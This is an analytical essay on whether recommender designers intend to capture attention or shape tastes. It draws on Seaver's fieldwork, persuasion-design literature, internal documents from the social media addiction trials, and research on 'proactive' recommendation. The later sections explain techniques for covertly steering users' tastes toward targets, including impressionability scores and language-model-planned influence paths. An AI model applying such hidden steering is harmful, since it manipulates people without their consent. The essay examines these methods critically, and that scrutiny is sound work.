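Whisper's founder, interviewed in the epilogue to Seaver's book, looks back on the power to shape taste that the company had built up and isn't sure it was a good idea. Recommenders were a minor feature when such companies started. Pandora once made kiosks for record shops, where a customer could type in an artist and get a few suggestions. People laughed at the idea that a computer could know their taste, and the makers, Seaver told Sugarman, mostly thought that what they had built was neat. Within a decade, nearly everything on a streaming service's screen came from the recommender. Seaver told Gillespie that few people in the field had been prepared for that much success.

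If anything, the founder's doubts suggest that the power to shape taste came as a surprise, so they don't show that Whisper had set out to gain it. But by the time of the interview, someone at the top of the trade believed in that power, and anyone who shares the belief and carries on can no longer call the effect unforeseen. Fieldwork among engineers can't establish whether the belief is true because, as Seaver told Robin, it can't answer questions about what happens to listeners.

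Other interviewees were also conflicted, particularly those who had ended up at the large streaming services. They usually responded by working on products for less popular artists, such as Spotify's "Fresh Finds" playlists. The economics of putting all recorded music on a few giant services seemed too settled for them to question.

### Where the talk of hooking came from

In his business book *Hooked* (2014), the entrepreneur Nir Eyal teaches companies to build products that people use out of habit. In his example, Facebook's users feel a pang of loneliness and are scrolling "before rational thought occurs". Books like his draw on the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who gave pigeons a lever that released food. The pigeons learned to press it, and they pressed it incessantly once the food came only some of the time.

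Eyal had trained at the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford, which B. J. Fogg founded in 1998. A co-founder of Instagram also trained there, as did Tristan Harris, a former Google product manager who became one of the industry's best-known critics. Fogg called his subject "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". According to Seaver, he later preferred "behavior design" because "captology" sounded too much like "capture".

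Critics have long called this manipulation, and Fogg and Eyal both answer that persuasion is voluntary. Fogg defines it as "a noncoercive attempt to change attitudes or behaviors", which excludes force and trickery. On this view Facebook can't make anybody do anything. But whether a particular app meets the definition is a separate question, and Eyal's own example is awkward for him, since people who scroll before they think haven't had much chance to agree. He could reply that many habits are voluntary. Most of us brush our teeth without thinking, could stop if we wanted to, and are glad that we don't. That is a good reply for apps that people are glad to use when they think about it, but not for apps they regret using, and retention figures don't distinguish the two.

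A designer who says "we only persuade" denies coercion but admits that they intend to change people's behaviour, because persuasion is a deliberate attempt to do so.

It is hard to tell how far any of this influenced the people who wrote recommenders. Seaver doesn't think Mike was alluding to Eyal's book. He thinks people in the software business had come to take for granted that users are creatures of habit, waiting for the right product to catch them, and he uses "captology" for that assumption as well as for Fogg's research. Mike's own explanation, that people come back if you play them hits, would have been familiar to radio programmers in 1965. So his vocabulary is evidence of a shared way of talking, but not that anyone at Willow used Fogg's psychology to choose songs.

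Seaver refers readers to a similar story about slot machines, Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012). Schüll, also an anthropologist, studied gamblers and the gambling industry in Las Vegas. The industry tracked "time on device", a measure very close to session length. Regular players told her that they played more to stay in "the zone", where they stopped being aware of anything else, than to win. Designers worked to remove whatever interrupted that state. Yet an executive at one manufacturer told her that the company's designers didn't think about addiction at all, only about beating their competitors.

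The comparison is useful mainly as a warning against relying on designers' sincerity. Those designers may well have been telling the truth about their thoughts, but they still built machines around the behaviour of people who couldn't stop. Oddly, Mike was the one who said "addicted". Perhaps people at a start-up can safely use the word as a boast, whereas in a casino it is a diagnosis that might come up in court. Payment also differs, since a gambler pays for every minute of play, often ruinously, while a music subscriber pays the same however long they listen.

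### How far to believe them

People's statements about their motives are weak evidence, but some are stronger than others. Developers had good reason to say that they wanted to help listeners, so the claim doesn't prove much by itself. It is somewhat more credible because they repeated it over years of conversation, and because people like Ellie did daily work that was consistent with it. Mike gained nothing by telling a researcher that he wanted to get people addicted, which makes his remark more believable. But he was also showing off over lunch, and he may have meant "addicted" loosely, as people do when they call a television series addictive.

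Readers can't check much of this. Mike and Willow are pseudonyms, and Seaver told Matt that he had sometimes changed details or merged several people into one voice, because some of them had told him things that would have got them into trouble. This protection probably made them franker, but it also means that nobody can compare what Mike said with Willow's records.

Seaver's position affected what he heard. He said in Platypod's *An Anthropology of Algorithmic Recommendation Systems* (2023) that he resembled his subjects, who were mostly white American men in their thirties, and that he worried about the book "coming across as being very nice". Pleasants (2024), reviewing it in *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, finds the makers earnest and often naïve about the social effects of their work, but not cynical. In another review, *Tailors of taste*, Billesbach (2024) objects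 that Seaver reports how the makers understand their own work but seldom examines this in light of the economics of their industry. This is a serious gap on the question of intention, because an engineer's good will doesn't tell us what the company would do if acting on it meant losing subscribers.

He also mainly interviewed engineers and research scientists. Huang would have liked him to separate their views from those of product managers and chief executives, who are more likely to decide what the software maximises. His interpretation also changed between his dissertation and the book, both called *Computing Taste*. In the dissertation's abstract, he argued that theories of taste are embedded in these systems. He told Gillespie that he realised only in the last stages of writing the book that the makers were trying not to have a theory of taste.

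Music may also be less contentious than social media. Most listeners don't upload their own songs, so music services see little like the quarrels that Facebook's ranking spread. In 2014 recommendation was still a sideline at many companies, and Seaver says his findings apply mainly to developers based in the United States.

People who have built video and social media recommenders say some of the same things. Goodrow also promises discovery, with his hundred hours of video for every person, though he speaks for the company. Ravi Iyer, who has left Meta and can speak for himself, says that engagement still dominates ranking, which is closer to Mike's account.

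Nikolaus Pöchhacker's *Democratic Algorithms* (2024) follows the making of a recommender at a German public broadcaster. German households pay for public broadcasting whether or not they watch it, so the engineers have no subscriptions to protect. This makes the broadcaster a good place to study how much of the talk about hooking users comes from the business model and how much from the profession. It is a poor guide to what engineers at TikTok say among themselves, since their company sells users' attention to advertisers.

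## What do company documents and sworn testimony show?

Outsiders can now partly compare what people at the biggest social media companies say with the companies' own records, which Seaver's readers can't do for Mike and Willow. Thousands of families, school districts and American states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner Google, accusing them of designing products that addict children. Their lawyers obtained internal emails, slides and chats, and questioned executives under oath. Much of this evidence became public between late 2025 and August 2026, through a federal case in Oakland and state trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Meta lost both state trials and agreed to pay $17 billion to end the Oakland trial, according to *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026).

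Some of the documents are better evidence of intention than others. A target for minutes of use shows what a company was trying to do. A study of users who struggle to stop shows what the company knew, if someone in charge read it. An employee's remark that the product is a drug shows what that employee thought. Press coverage tends to lead with such remarks, though they are the weakest evidence of the company's aims.

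### Minutes as a target

Jurors in Los Angeles saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentage points, Shepparton News reported. The target for 2016 was 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of executives' emails, lists a message from Zuckerberg, dated 28 December 2015, about the company's goals for 2016. The message comes from Tennessee's suit against Meta and may be one of the emails the jurors saw.

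The company soon had a target for teenagers as well. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email, a court exhibit in Oakland, that gave "teen time spent" as the overall company goal. The school districts' main brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes slightly weaker wording from the deposition of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in which Zuckerberg "is suggesting" that teen time spent be the top goal for 2017.

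In a sworn deposition that the New Mexico jury watched, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", but said that the company had focused on other metrics from some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). There is therefore little doubt that before 2017 Meta planned to hold more of people's attention.

The dispute is about what came later. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that he didn't give his Instagram teams goals for increasing the time people spend. Mark Lanier, the plaintiffs' lawyer in Los Angeles, used the old emails to challenge this, but a goal from 2015 doesn't contradict a present-tense statement made in 2024. Two newer documents are harder to reconcile with his testimony. *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes one that set out "milestones"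 in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. That is a little under 5% a year, much less than the 12% Zuckerberg wanted in 2016. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes the other, Mosseri's performance review for 2022, which gave his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

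Zuckerberg answered that he had at some point decided against giving teams specific goals for time spent, and that Meta had focused on "utility and value" instead. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, and said it was one of the few measures a company has of its progress against competitors. He said people will do something more if it is valuable, and distinguished expecting this from telling a team to make it happen. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that he also appealed to Meta's own interest in his testimony, asking why anyone would stay with an app they weren't enjoying. He added that teenagers bring in less than 1% of revenue.

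This position is coherent, and a company can project 46 minutes without trying to bring it about. Managers' reactions when use fell behind the milestone would settle the matter, but the reports of the trial don't describe them. Zuckerberg was less convincing when Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. "I'm not sure what to say to that," he replied, then said that it could be true but didn't apply here. Time spent has the same weakness as a proxy here as at Netflix and Willow.

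The "other metrics" may also have been about attention. In December 2020 a senior data scientist at Meta, who had a doctorate in neuroscience and had taught a university course on addiction, commented on an internal study of self-control (Exhibit 139 in the Oakland case). The data scientist worried that the goal of "driving sessions", or visits, encouraged Meta to make its product "more addictive" without making it much more valuable to users. Facebook also weakened its demotion of posts "bad for the world" for the sake of visits. Zuckerberg may be right that Meta had stopped setting goals for minutes, but the company seems to have kept pursuing attention, measured in visits.

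Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned to advise Instagram on well-being from 2019 to 2021, gave the Oakland jury similar testimony. He said Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this was bad for users, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). He is a committed critic who has testified against Meta in three trials, but he also saw more of the company than most critics have.

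YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day was already public, but some of the language in its internal documents was not. Bridgette Norring, whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer he met through Snapchat, attached company documents to her testimony to the US Senate. A 2016 YouTube document in Norring (2026) gives the company's priorities as "We aspire to create an app that is … Addictive", and adds that the app should "compel users to come back more and more often". Whoever wrote this may have used "addictive" as loosely as Mike did, but the second phrase plainly means that YouTube wanted more return visits. A 2018 document describes an initiative to make YouTube "a daily habit", partly by using models to predict how often to refresh the feed for people who visit several times a day.

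### What the companies knew

Meta's researchers defined "problematic use" as feeling guilty about Facebook or unable to control one's use of it, very often or all the time, and also reporting that it harmed one's sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. In 2018 they surveyed 20,000 American users and matched the answers to a month of activity. They put severe problematic use at 3.1% and mild problematic use at 55%, and someone emailed the results to Zuckerberg (Exhibit 81). The plaintiffs complain in their brief that Meta then published only the 3.1% and called it an upper bound. In 2019 the researchers surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions and got 12.5%. The difference suggests that such figures depend heavily on the wording of the survey, though Zuckerberg conceded in his deposition that even 3% of Facebook's users would be millions of people.

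Meta also started an experiment that asked randomly chosen people to stop using its apps for a month. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta stopped the project, saying that bad press had biased the participants. That worry is reasonable, because participants know whether they have quit and may report what they expect to feel. But Nick Clegg, then one of Meta's top executives, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect.

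At least one warning about addiction was addressed to Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed. In 2017 a data science intern consulted Nir Eyal, who wrote *Hooked*, surveyed 1,300 users, and published an internal note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The intern's model identified nearly 200,000 people whom "we could call addicted", and the intern asked to discuss this with Mosseri. Mosseri said in his deposition that he "can't meet with every intern that reaches out". That is reasonable, but it also suggests that the subject carried little weight.

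By 2018 at the latest, then, Meta's leaders could foresee that some people would use Facebook more than they wanted to. This doesn't show that the leaders wanted it to happen, and a company might commission such research to fix the problem. Meta's lawyer told the Oakland court that the company had introduced tools for managing time in 2018 and special accounts for teenagers in 2024.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, described a choice between the two aims in his testimony. His team wanted "take a break" reminders to be on by default for younger teenagers, because few people switch on such a feature for themselves. Managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he told the jury, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration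 over safety feature*). By Bratman's test, this is good evidence of intention: the company ruled out an option because it would have reduced use. Meta later made the reminders a default for teenagers, after 29 states had sued it. Mosseri, questioned about how few teenagers had used them at first, objected that the lawyer was picking on one safety feature out of many.

Other companies had made similar discoveries. *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a list of exhibits compiled by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, includes YouTube slides from February 2018 concluding that limiting autoplay at night could save people some sleep (Exhibit 774). Slides from 2021 give "we're not?" as the answer to how YouTube measures well-being (Exhibit 1061). TikTok staff wrote in a September 2021 strategy paper that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant"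 (Exhibit 537). They were arguing for better tools to help users manage their time, so the paper is evidence both that TikTok knew about the problem and that some of them wanted to address it.

Mosseri testified that he doesn't believe heavy users of social media are clinically addicted (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). That is compatible with people using Instagram heavily and regretting it, which is roughly what Meta's researchers meant by problematic use. When one of them asked whether to call it addiction, the reply was "we would never want to say that!" The distinction between addiction and problematic use matters much less for the question of intention than for diagnosis, because a company can aim for more use than people want without making anyone clinically ill. Mosseri also testified that decisions that are profitable but bad for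 people's well-being are "not good for the company, over the long run".

Both executives played down the internal research. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial* quotes Mosseri as saying that "most research is surveys" and that Meta runs hundreds of them a month. Surveys can support more than one interpretation. In Oakland, the states cited one in which a fifth of teenagers felt worse after using the apps, and Meta pointed out that 41% in the same survey felt positive.

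### "IG is a drug"

The most famous exhibit is a chat between two user-experience researchers at Meta on 10 September 2020 (Exhibit 74). The plaintiffs' brief joins "oh my gosh yall IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers" with an ellipsis. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* attributed both lines to a single alarmed researcher. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of Meta, restores some of the omitted text, "Lol, I mean , all social media". According to Katzenberger (2025), in *‘We’re basically pushers’*, a second employee wrote that reply, and the first said in a deposition that the comments were sarcastic.

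With the omitted words restored, the exchange sounds more like two colleagues joking. But sarcasm can't explain the rest of the chat, in which one of them describes bringing up dopamine at a review meeting, says that Mosseri "freaked out", and complains that directives from above are all about "making sure people keep coming back for more". The remarks about brain chemistry are one employee's theory. The complaint about directives is second-hand evidence of a goal, and it fits the concern about "driving sessions" that the data scientist raised three months later.

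Some of the other quotations are weaker evidence than they first appear. An expert witness for the plaintiffs quoted a line from a TikTok document, "We give spinach to kids in China and opium to kids in America". TikTok replied that the document was only citing other people who had made this false claim, which is plausible because Tristan Harris had said nearly the same thing on American television in 2022. The words "built with the intention of being addictive" appear in YouTube slides from April 2018, but the slides are a review of outside literature and the sentence begins "Researchers feel that" (Exhibit 775). The Snap employee who wrote in January 2017 of "some mass psychosis where 17 million people must keep the streaks going" was writing about Snap's own product, in which streaks count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged pictures. The employee went on to welcome a change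 that would make streaks more fun.

The companies have a point when they complain about selective quotation. Meta told Katzenberger that the allegations rest on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and Google said that the lawsuits "fundamentally misunderstand" how YouTube works. Most of the documents behind the filing he described were still sealed or appeared only in part, some with the senders' names blacked out, and lawyers who want to win a case choose the most damaging lines. The complaint is weaker for the targets for time spent, which Zuckerberg explained without suggesting that anyone had misquoted them.

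### The feed and the features around it

Much of this evidence isn't about recommenders. A service that showed every post in date order could still have infinite scroll, autoplay, streaks and constant notifications. A 2017 Meta document in Norring's packet, for example, lists sending notifications at night as a "solution" for raising teenagers' engagement. In 2020 Instagram planned to make teenagers' accounts private by default, but dropped the plan after staff estimated that it would reduce daily users by about 2.2%. These decisions show how much Meta cared about use, but the ranking formula played no part in them. The documents about weak age checks are even less relevant to recommenders, because they concern who uses the service rather than how it affects them.

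The lawyers had reason to concentrate on such features because American courts have treated a platform's choice of what to show as protected speech, which makes it safer to sue over a notification than over a ranking. The record therefore probably under-represents the recommender.

Meta's *H2/H1 2018 Youth Team Review*, which the plaintiffs' lawyers put online in 2026, reports on a team that had set out to help teenagers join Facebook and find their friends. The team switched to a new goal, "find levers for growth", and found three that raised teenagers' use. According to The Tech Oversight Project's summary, these were getting teenagers to fill in their school, demoting memes in the feed, and boosting posts by other teenagers. The last two are changes to ranking. The team was looking for ways to increase use, changed what the recommender showed, and measured the result, which is a very clear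 case of using a recommender as a means to attention.

In chats from 2023, also in Norring's packet, Meta employees discussed the lawsuits and asked why the company was building so many safety tools. "We literally are optimizing teen feeds for engagement," one wrote. Another explained that a team called Relevance is free to optimise for engagement, and a separate team, XI, then "runs around trying to pick up the pieces". One employee thought Meta could stop optimising for engagement "at very little topline cost". If that is right, Meta kept an objective that its staff thought indefensible and that earned it little, and habit or the way it divides its teams may explain this better than greed. In 2024 an employee imagined having to tell the public that Meta ranks a child's Facebook by "what makes them consume the most content IDs".

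The harshest description of the algorithm, as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", is hard to assess because Luciano-Adams reports it without an author or a date. In his testimony, Zuckerberg disagreed that Meta's algorithm is designed simply to maximise engagement. He is probably right about "simply", because Facebook has added surveys and quality scores to its ranking. But Ravi Iyer's statement that engagement is still the dominant term in the ranking would also be true.

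Someone at Meta warned in Exhibit 77 that "sophisticated reinforcement learning might increase the problem of tech addiction". Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a feed, that reward can be engagement over many visits instead of a response to the next post. TikTok considered letting "vulnerable users" reset their recommendations or switch to a feed that isn't personalised, and worried about the effect on advertising revenue.

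An internal Meta test in 2019 shows that engineers can describe an algorithm as working "as intended" even when it produces a result no one wanted. Instagram had suggested a child's account to an adult who was behaving like a groomer. The staff who investigated wrote, "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended." They found that minors made up 7% of the accounts recommended to adults in general but 27% of those recommended to suspected groomers. The software had presumably learned which accounts such people would follow and offered them more, as its designers had specified. Once the staff had reported these figures, however, Meta could foresee the effect. A 2024 document in the packet suggests that Meta began to deal with the problem only in the second half of 2023.

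Nearly all the warnings came from researchers and well-being staff, who don't set the weights. Volichenko said he was told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits, and he thought his experience there confirmed it. So a memo about addiction shows that somebody at Meta was worried, but not what the people who ranked the feed were thinking, or even whether they read it. The ranking staff's records of which A/B tests they ran, and why they shipped one version over another, would be much better evidence.

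### Tastes

None of these documents states an aim to change what people like to watch or read. The closest is deposition testimony (Exhibit 7B) that Meta had wondered whether taste in social media apps might be like taste in music, where you "find your tastes early on and stick with them over time". Meta found that people who joined Facebook at 13 stayed longer than those who joined later in their teens, and one document estimated their lifetime value at about $350 each. In 2018 Instagram planned to recruit "teen tastemakers" aged 13 to 17 to promote it at their high schools, with rewards such as gift cards and branded hats. Meta clearly hoped to give teenagers a lasting preference for its own apps over rivals such as Snapchat. Like most advertising, this aims to shape preferences, but it doesn't require teenagers to like any particular kind of video.

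When the documents discuss changes in what people think or feel about other things, they treat these changes as a danger. An undated YouTube draft on teenagers' well-being (Exhibit 732) names two main challenges: prolonged use that viewers didn't intend, and recommendations of poor videos that "convey & normalize unhealthy beliefs or behaviors". A senior researcher at Instagram wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase use, and that because Meta relied on AI, it couldn't control when content was being "strategically leveraged to manipulate the opinions and moods of individual people" (Exhibit 105, which the plaintiffs' brief dates to around the end of 2019 on one page and to 2017 on another). The researcher accused Meta of exploiting its users to get their attention, but attributed the manipulation of opinions and moods to other people using Instagram,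 and wanted to warn the public about it.

The absence of a memo about changing tastes is weak evidence that no company planned to change them. The plaintiffs were suing over addiction, so their lawyers looked for evidence about time spent, lost sleep and dopamine. A plan to change users' tastes would not have helped their case, and they might have left it out of the brief. Still, such a plan would have required some measure of taste, and the Meta surveys that the brief describes asked people about their sleep, mood and self-control, not whether their tastes had changed.

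## Do some designers set out to change tastes?

Computer scientists have published several plans to change what people like, though the court records contain none. Since 2022, researchers in a small field known as "influential" or "proactive" recommendation have been designing software that leads people to want an item they had no interest in. Companies have milder projects for widening users' interests, and some also sell or give away extra places in their recommendations.

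These projects differ in whether they aim to change what a service shows people (exposure), what people play (consumption), or what they still want once the service stops promoting it (lasting taste).

### From *The Matrix* to *The Notebook*

Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Influential Recommender System* and were open about its commercial purpose. A business may want customers to like a new or promoted product that doesn't interest them. An ordinary recommender won't help, because it follows the interests people already have, and just showing them the product is unlikely to persuade them. Zhu and colleagues propose an "influence path", a series of recommendations that starts near the user's current interests and gradually approaches the target product.

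In their example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the platform wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. Another viewer of *The Matrix* went on to *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, so Eric will probably accept those. *Avatar* has a love story and the same director as *Titanic*, and people who like *Titanic* tend to like *The Notebook*.

The software also estimates each user's "impressionability", or how readily they accept outside influence, and moves more directly toward the target when the user is more impressionable. In the film tests, this raised the share of paths that reached the target from 23.2% to 25.9%.

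### How one method works

*Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method. It represents each user and item as a list of numbers, and the better a user's numbers match an item's, the more the user is predicted to like it. Suppose there are only two numbers, for action and comedy. A viewer who watches only action is (1, 0), and the platform's target is a pure comedy, (0, 1).

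An ordinary recommender first estimates the probability that the viewer will accept each candidate. The method then works out each candidate's guiding value, which is how much closer to the target the viewer would be after watching it. For this, Bi and colleagues assume that everything people watch pulls their taste a fixed fraction of the way towards it. The guiding value is then proportional to

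(item − viewer) · target

which in this example is just the candidate's comedy number minus the viewer's. The method multiplies the probability by the guiding value and recommends the item with the highest result. These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | (Action, comedy) | Probability | Guiding value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-chase thriller | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Police comedy | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
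| Target comedy | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

An ordinary recommender would show the thriller, but this one shows the police comedy, which the viewer may well accept and which would move their taste in the intended direction. If each film a viewer watches shifts their taste a fifth of the way toward that film, the police comedy moves the viewer to (0.94, 0.14), and the software recalculates from there. If the viewer skips it, the software uses that information to find another route.

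This passes Bratman's test, because the software checks its progress towards the target and adjusts when it falls behind. Unlike Zhu, Bi and colleagues want to counter filter bubbles and the polarisation of opinion. But their method accepts any target, including one that would narrow a person's interests, and in their experiments they picked 50 targets at random.

### Testing on users who don't exist

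Researchers mostly score a method on how much it raises the user's estimated interest in the target and how often the user accepts the items recommended along the way. Over 20 rounds, Bi and colleagues raised interest in the target by 0.26, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while an ordinary recommender left it almost unchanged. But users accepted only 40% of recommendations, down from 56%.

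All 6,034 of those users were simulated. Whenever a user accepted an item, the simulator moved that user's taste a fifth of the way towards it, the same kind of rule the method assumes. So the method works if tastes move that way, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

Zhu and colleagues used real viewing and listening histories but simulated users' reactions with a second recommender trained on those histories. It was a rough substitute, since its top 20 guesses included the film a person actually watched next only 26% of the time, and for musical artists the figure was 5%. Within 20 steps, 25.9% of the film paths and 14.2% of the music paths "reached" the target, which means only that the software recommended it. Zhu and colleagues assumed that users accept every recommendation, and they acknowledge that a trial with real people would be better.

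Later researchers have mostly improved the planning. In *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024), a language model writes the path and is instructed to include the target but not to recommend it straight away. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) describes an indirect approach, in which the system shows the target to the user's contacts and lets their interest influence the user.

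*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains the planner by reinforcement learning. It considers users whose tastes a platform needs to shift, for instance because a streaming service "has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue". With standard training, the software soon gave everyone nearly the same path of ten items, the maximum length, because each extra item earned a little more reward on average. Subtracting the average reward fixed this, and the paths settled at about four items. The resulting planner beat earlier methods, including some from 2025 that plan with language models. But on data about video games, the typical user's estimated probability of accepting the target roughly tripled under one model standing in for users and rose by only about a fifth under another. Because the measured change in taste depends so much on the model, it doesn't yet establish how much real people's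 tastes would change.

The aim in all this work is to change taste, or at least a model's estimate of it. Zhu and Hou write mainly about what platforms need. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, want to help creators whose work few people see, by gradually leading users to appreciate it. They also point out that most earlier researchers don't clearly specify how to choose the target, which is an odd thing to leave open. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, deliberately trained recommenders to shift simulated users' political opinions, as a warning of what might become possible. (Whether software could learn to steer people without such instructions is a separate question.)

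A few researchers have tried to broaden the tastes of real people. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), researchers recommended varied electronic music every day for 12 weeks to 110 people who mostly didn't know or like it, and collected their opinions as well as their listening data. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen also followed people over time, because new tastes can take longer than one session to develop.

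### Exploration at the big companies

No commercial service is known to use any of these influence paths, but companies do use exploration. The word used to mean trying out items on users to learn how they respond, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, define it as "broadening user experiences beyond their established preferences". They work at YouTube, Google DeepMind and Google Labs, and their system is in use on a short-video platform with billions of users. One language model suggests topics that are new to the viewer, and another, trained on how earlier viewers responded, picks the most promising. When the engineers tried training the first model directly on viewers' responses, it kept suggesting reliably popular topics such as cats, toys and the Korean pop group BTS.

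Exploration has no target in Zhu's sense, because any new interest will do. The engineers say that broader interests encourage long-term engagement, and they judge the system partly by how much people watch and how many are active. So they intend to widen people's interests, but largely as a way to get more of their attention. The company probably wouldn't keep the system if wider interests made people visit less.

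Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, come closer to treating taste as a result in its own right. Their model, also built at Google, describes each viewer's interests in words and adds three "creative and exploratory" ones. In a live test of over 30 days, the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. The engineers conclude that chance discoveries became "sustained, long-term interests". The data don't establish this, because viewers may already have had those interests, and the system was also designed to revive old ones. The recommender's ranking stage still favoured familiar videos. It showed the exploratory ones 41% less often, although people were 14% more likely to watch them when they appeared.

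Other companies' aims have more to do with consumption. Facebook's video service used a system called *PIE* (2023) to connect people with creators they hadn't watched before, and counted the connections. A 2021 paper written partly by Spotify researchers, reprinted in the thesis *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), is titled "Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms". Spotify also has a commercial reason to encourage variety, because people who listen to a wide range of music are more likely to become subscribers and to stay. But it doesn't always aim for variety. In the experiment behind *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Spotify recommended podcasts purely to get people to listen to more of them.

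More novelty doesn't always benefit the user, either. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that people with short histories on a service reach their limit for novelty sooner, so trying to broaden everyone's tastes to the same degree suits some users much better than others.

### Paid promotion and heating

In 2020 Spotify introduced Discovery Mode, which lets artists and labels choose songs for extra promotion in radio and autoplay sessions in exchange for a lower royalty on the resulting plays. Spotify said at the launch that it would pull back songs that listeners didn't respond to. The label buys exposure in the hope that people will listen, and the arrangement serves both the label and Spotify. Listeners might benefit too, but the song is promoted because somebody paid for it. Promotion doesn't necessarily narrow what people hear. MSI's *Does Music Streaming Favor the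 Mainstream?* summarises research in which streaming algorithms favoured promoted artists while people's listening expanded overall.

TikTok staff have promoted individual videos by hand. Forbes reported in January 2023 that employees could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views, and that TikTok did not tell viewers. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok said they made up about 0.002% of the videos in feeds. Both figures could be right, because heating gives a few videos many views. TikTok said it promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. Forbes's sources said that TikTok also used heating to court influencers and brands, and that some employees had heated their own accounts.

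Heating is the clearest exception to the rule that nobody at a company decides which video a given person sees. It was meant to increase views, and neither account mentions any interest in what viewers would like afterwards. Heating could still have affected what they liked later, because recommenders learn from how people respond to a temporary promotion. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) documents lasting changes in engagement after a short campaign for social good.

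### Diversity by design

Public broadcasters steer people too, but they do so openly. German law, for example, requires them to reflect a range of opinion. The legal scholar Natali Helberger and two colleagues argued in 2018 that "exposure diversity" should be a design principle for recommenders. In 2021, a team led by Sanne Vrijenhoek that included Helberger proposed ways to measure it, such as how much different people's recommendations overlap in the news stories they cover and how often minority voices appear.

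These measures track exposure, so a viewer who is shown a documentary about farming and skips it counts the same as one who watches to the end. They are meant to benefit the public as a whole, on the theory that it governs itself better when people come across views they wouldn't have looked for. Some broadcasters have also wanted to shape tastes. John Reith, who ran the BBC in the 1920s, thought that few people knew what they wanted and very few knew what they needed.

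### Who agreed to the target?

The best defence of all these designers is that every selection influences people's tastes. A screen has room for only a few items, and even a recommender that ranks by predicted clicks affects what people come to like, without anyone having considered how. Bi and colleagues argue that such systems reinforce the interests people already have. Many people also enjoy having their tastes widened, and thank the teacher or radio presenter who did it.

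This argument works well as a defence of exploration. It is much less convincing for influence paths, because having to recommend something doesn't entitle designers to choose where a user's tastes should end up, and Eric never agreed to be led to *The Notebook*.

Even if he loves the film, he may care how he came to love it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that people care about how their preferences form as well as which ones they end up with. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste through study but object to acquiring it through a process they weren't aware of. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a similar view, in which manipulation is hidden influence on people's behaviour that they couldn't endorse on reflection. One test is whether the method would still work if the user knew about it. A playlist called "Learn to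 love jazz" would, and an influence path might, though nobody seems to have tried one on users who had been told about it.

The impressionability score is harder to defend, because the software pushes hardest on the people who are most easily influenced. Zhu and colleagues present the score as a way of being considerate to everyone else, whom the software steers more gently.

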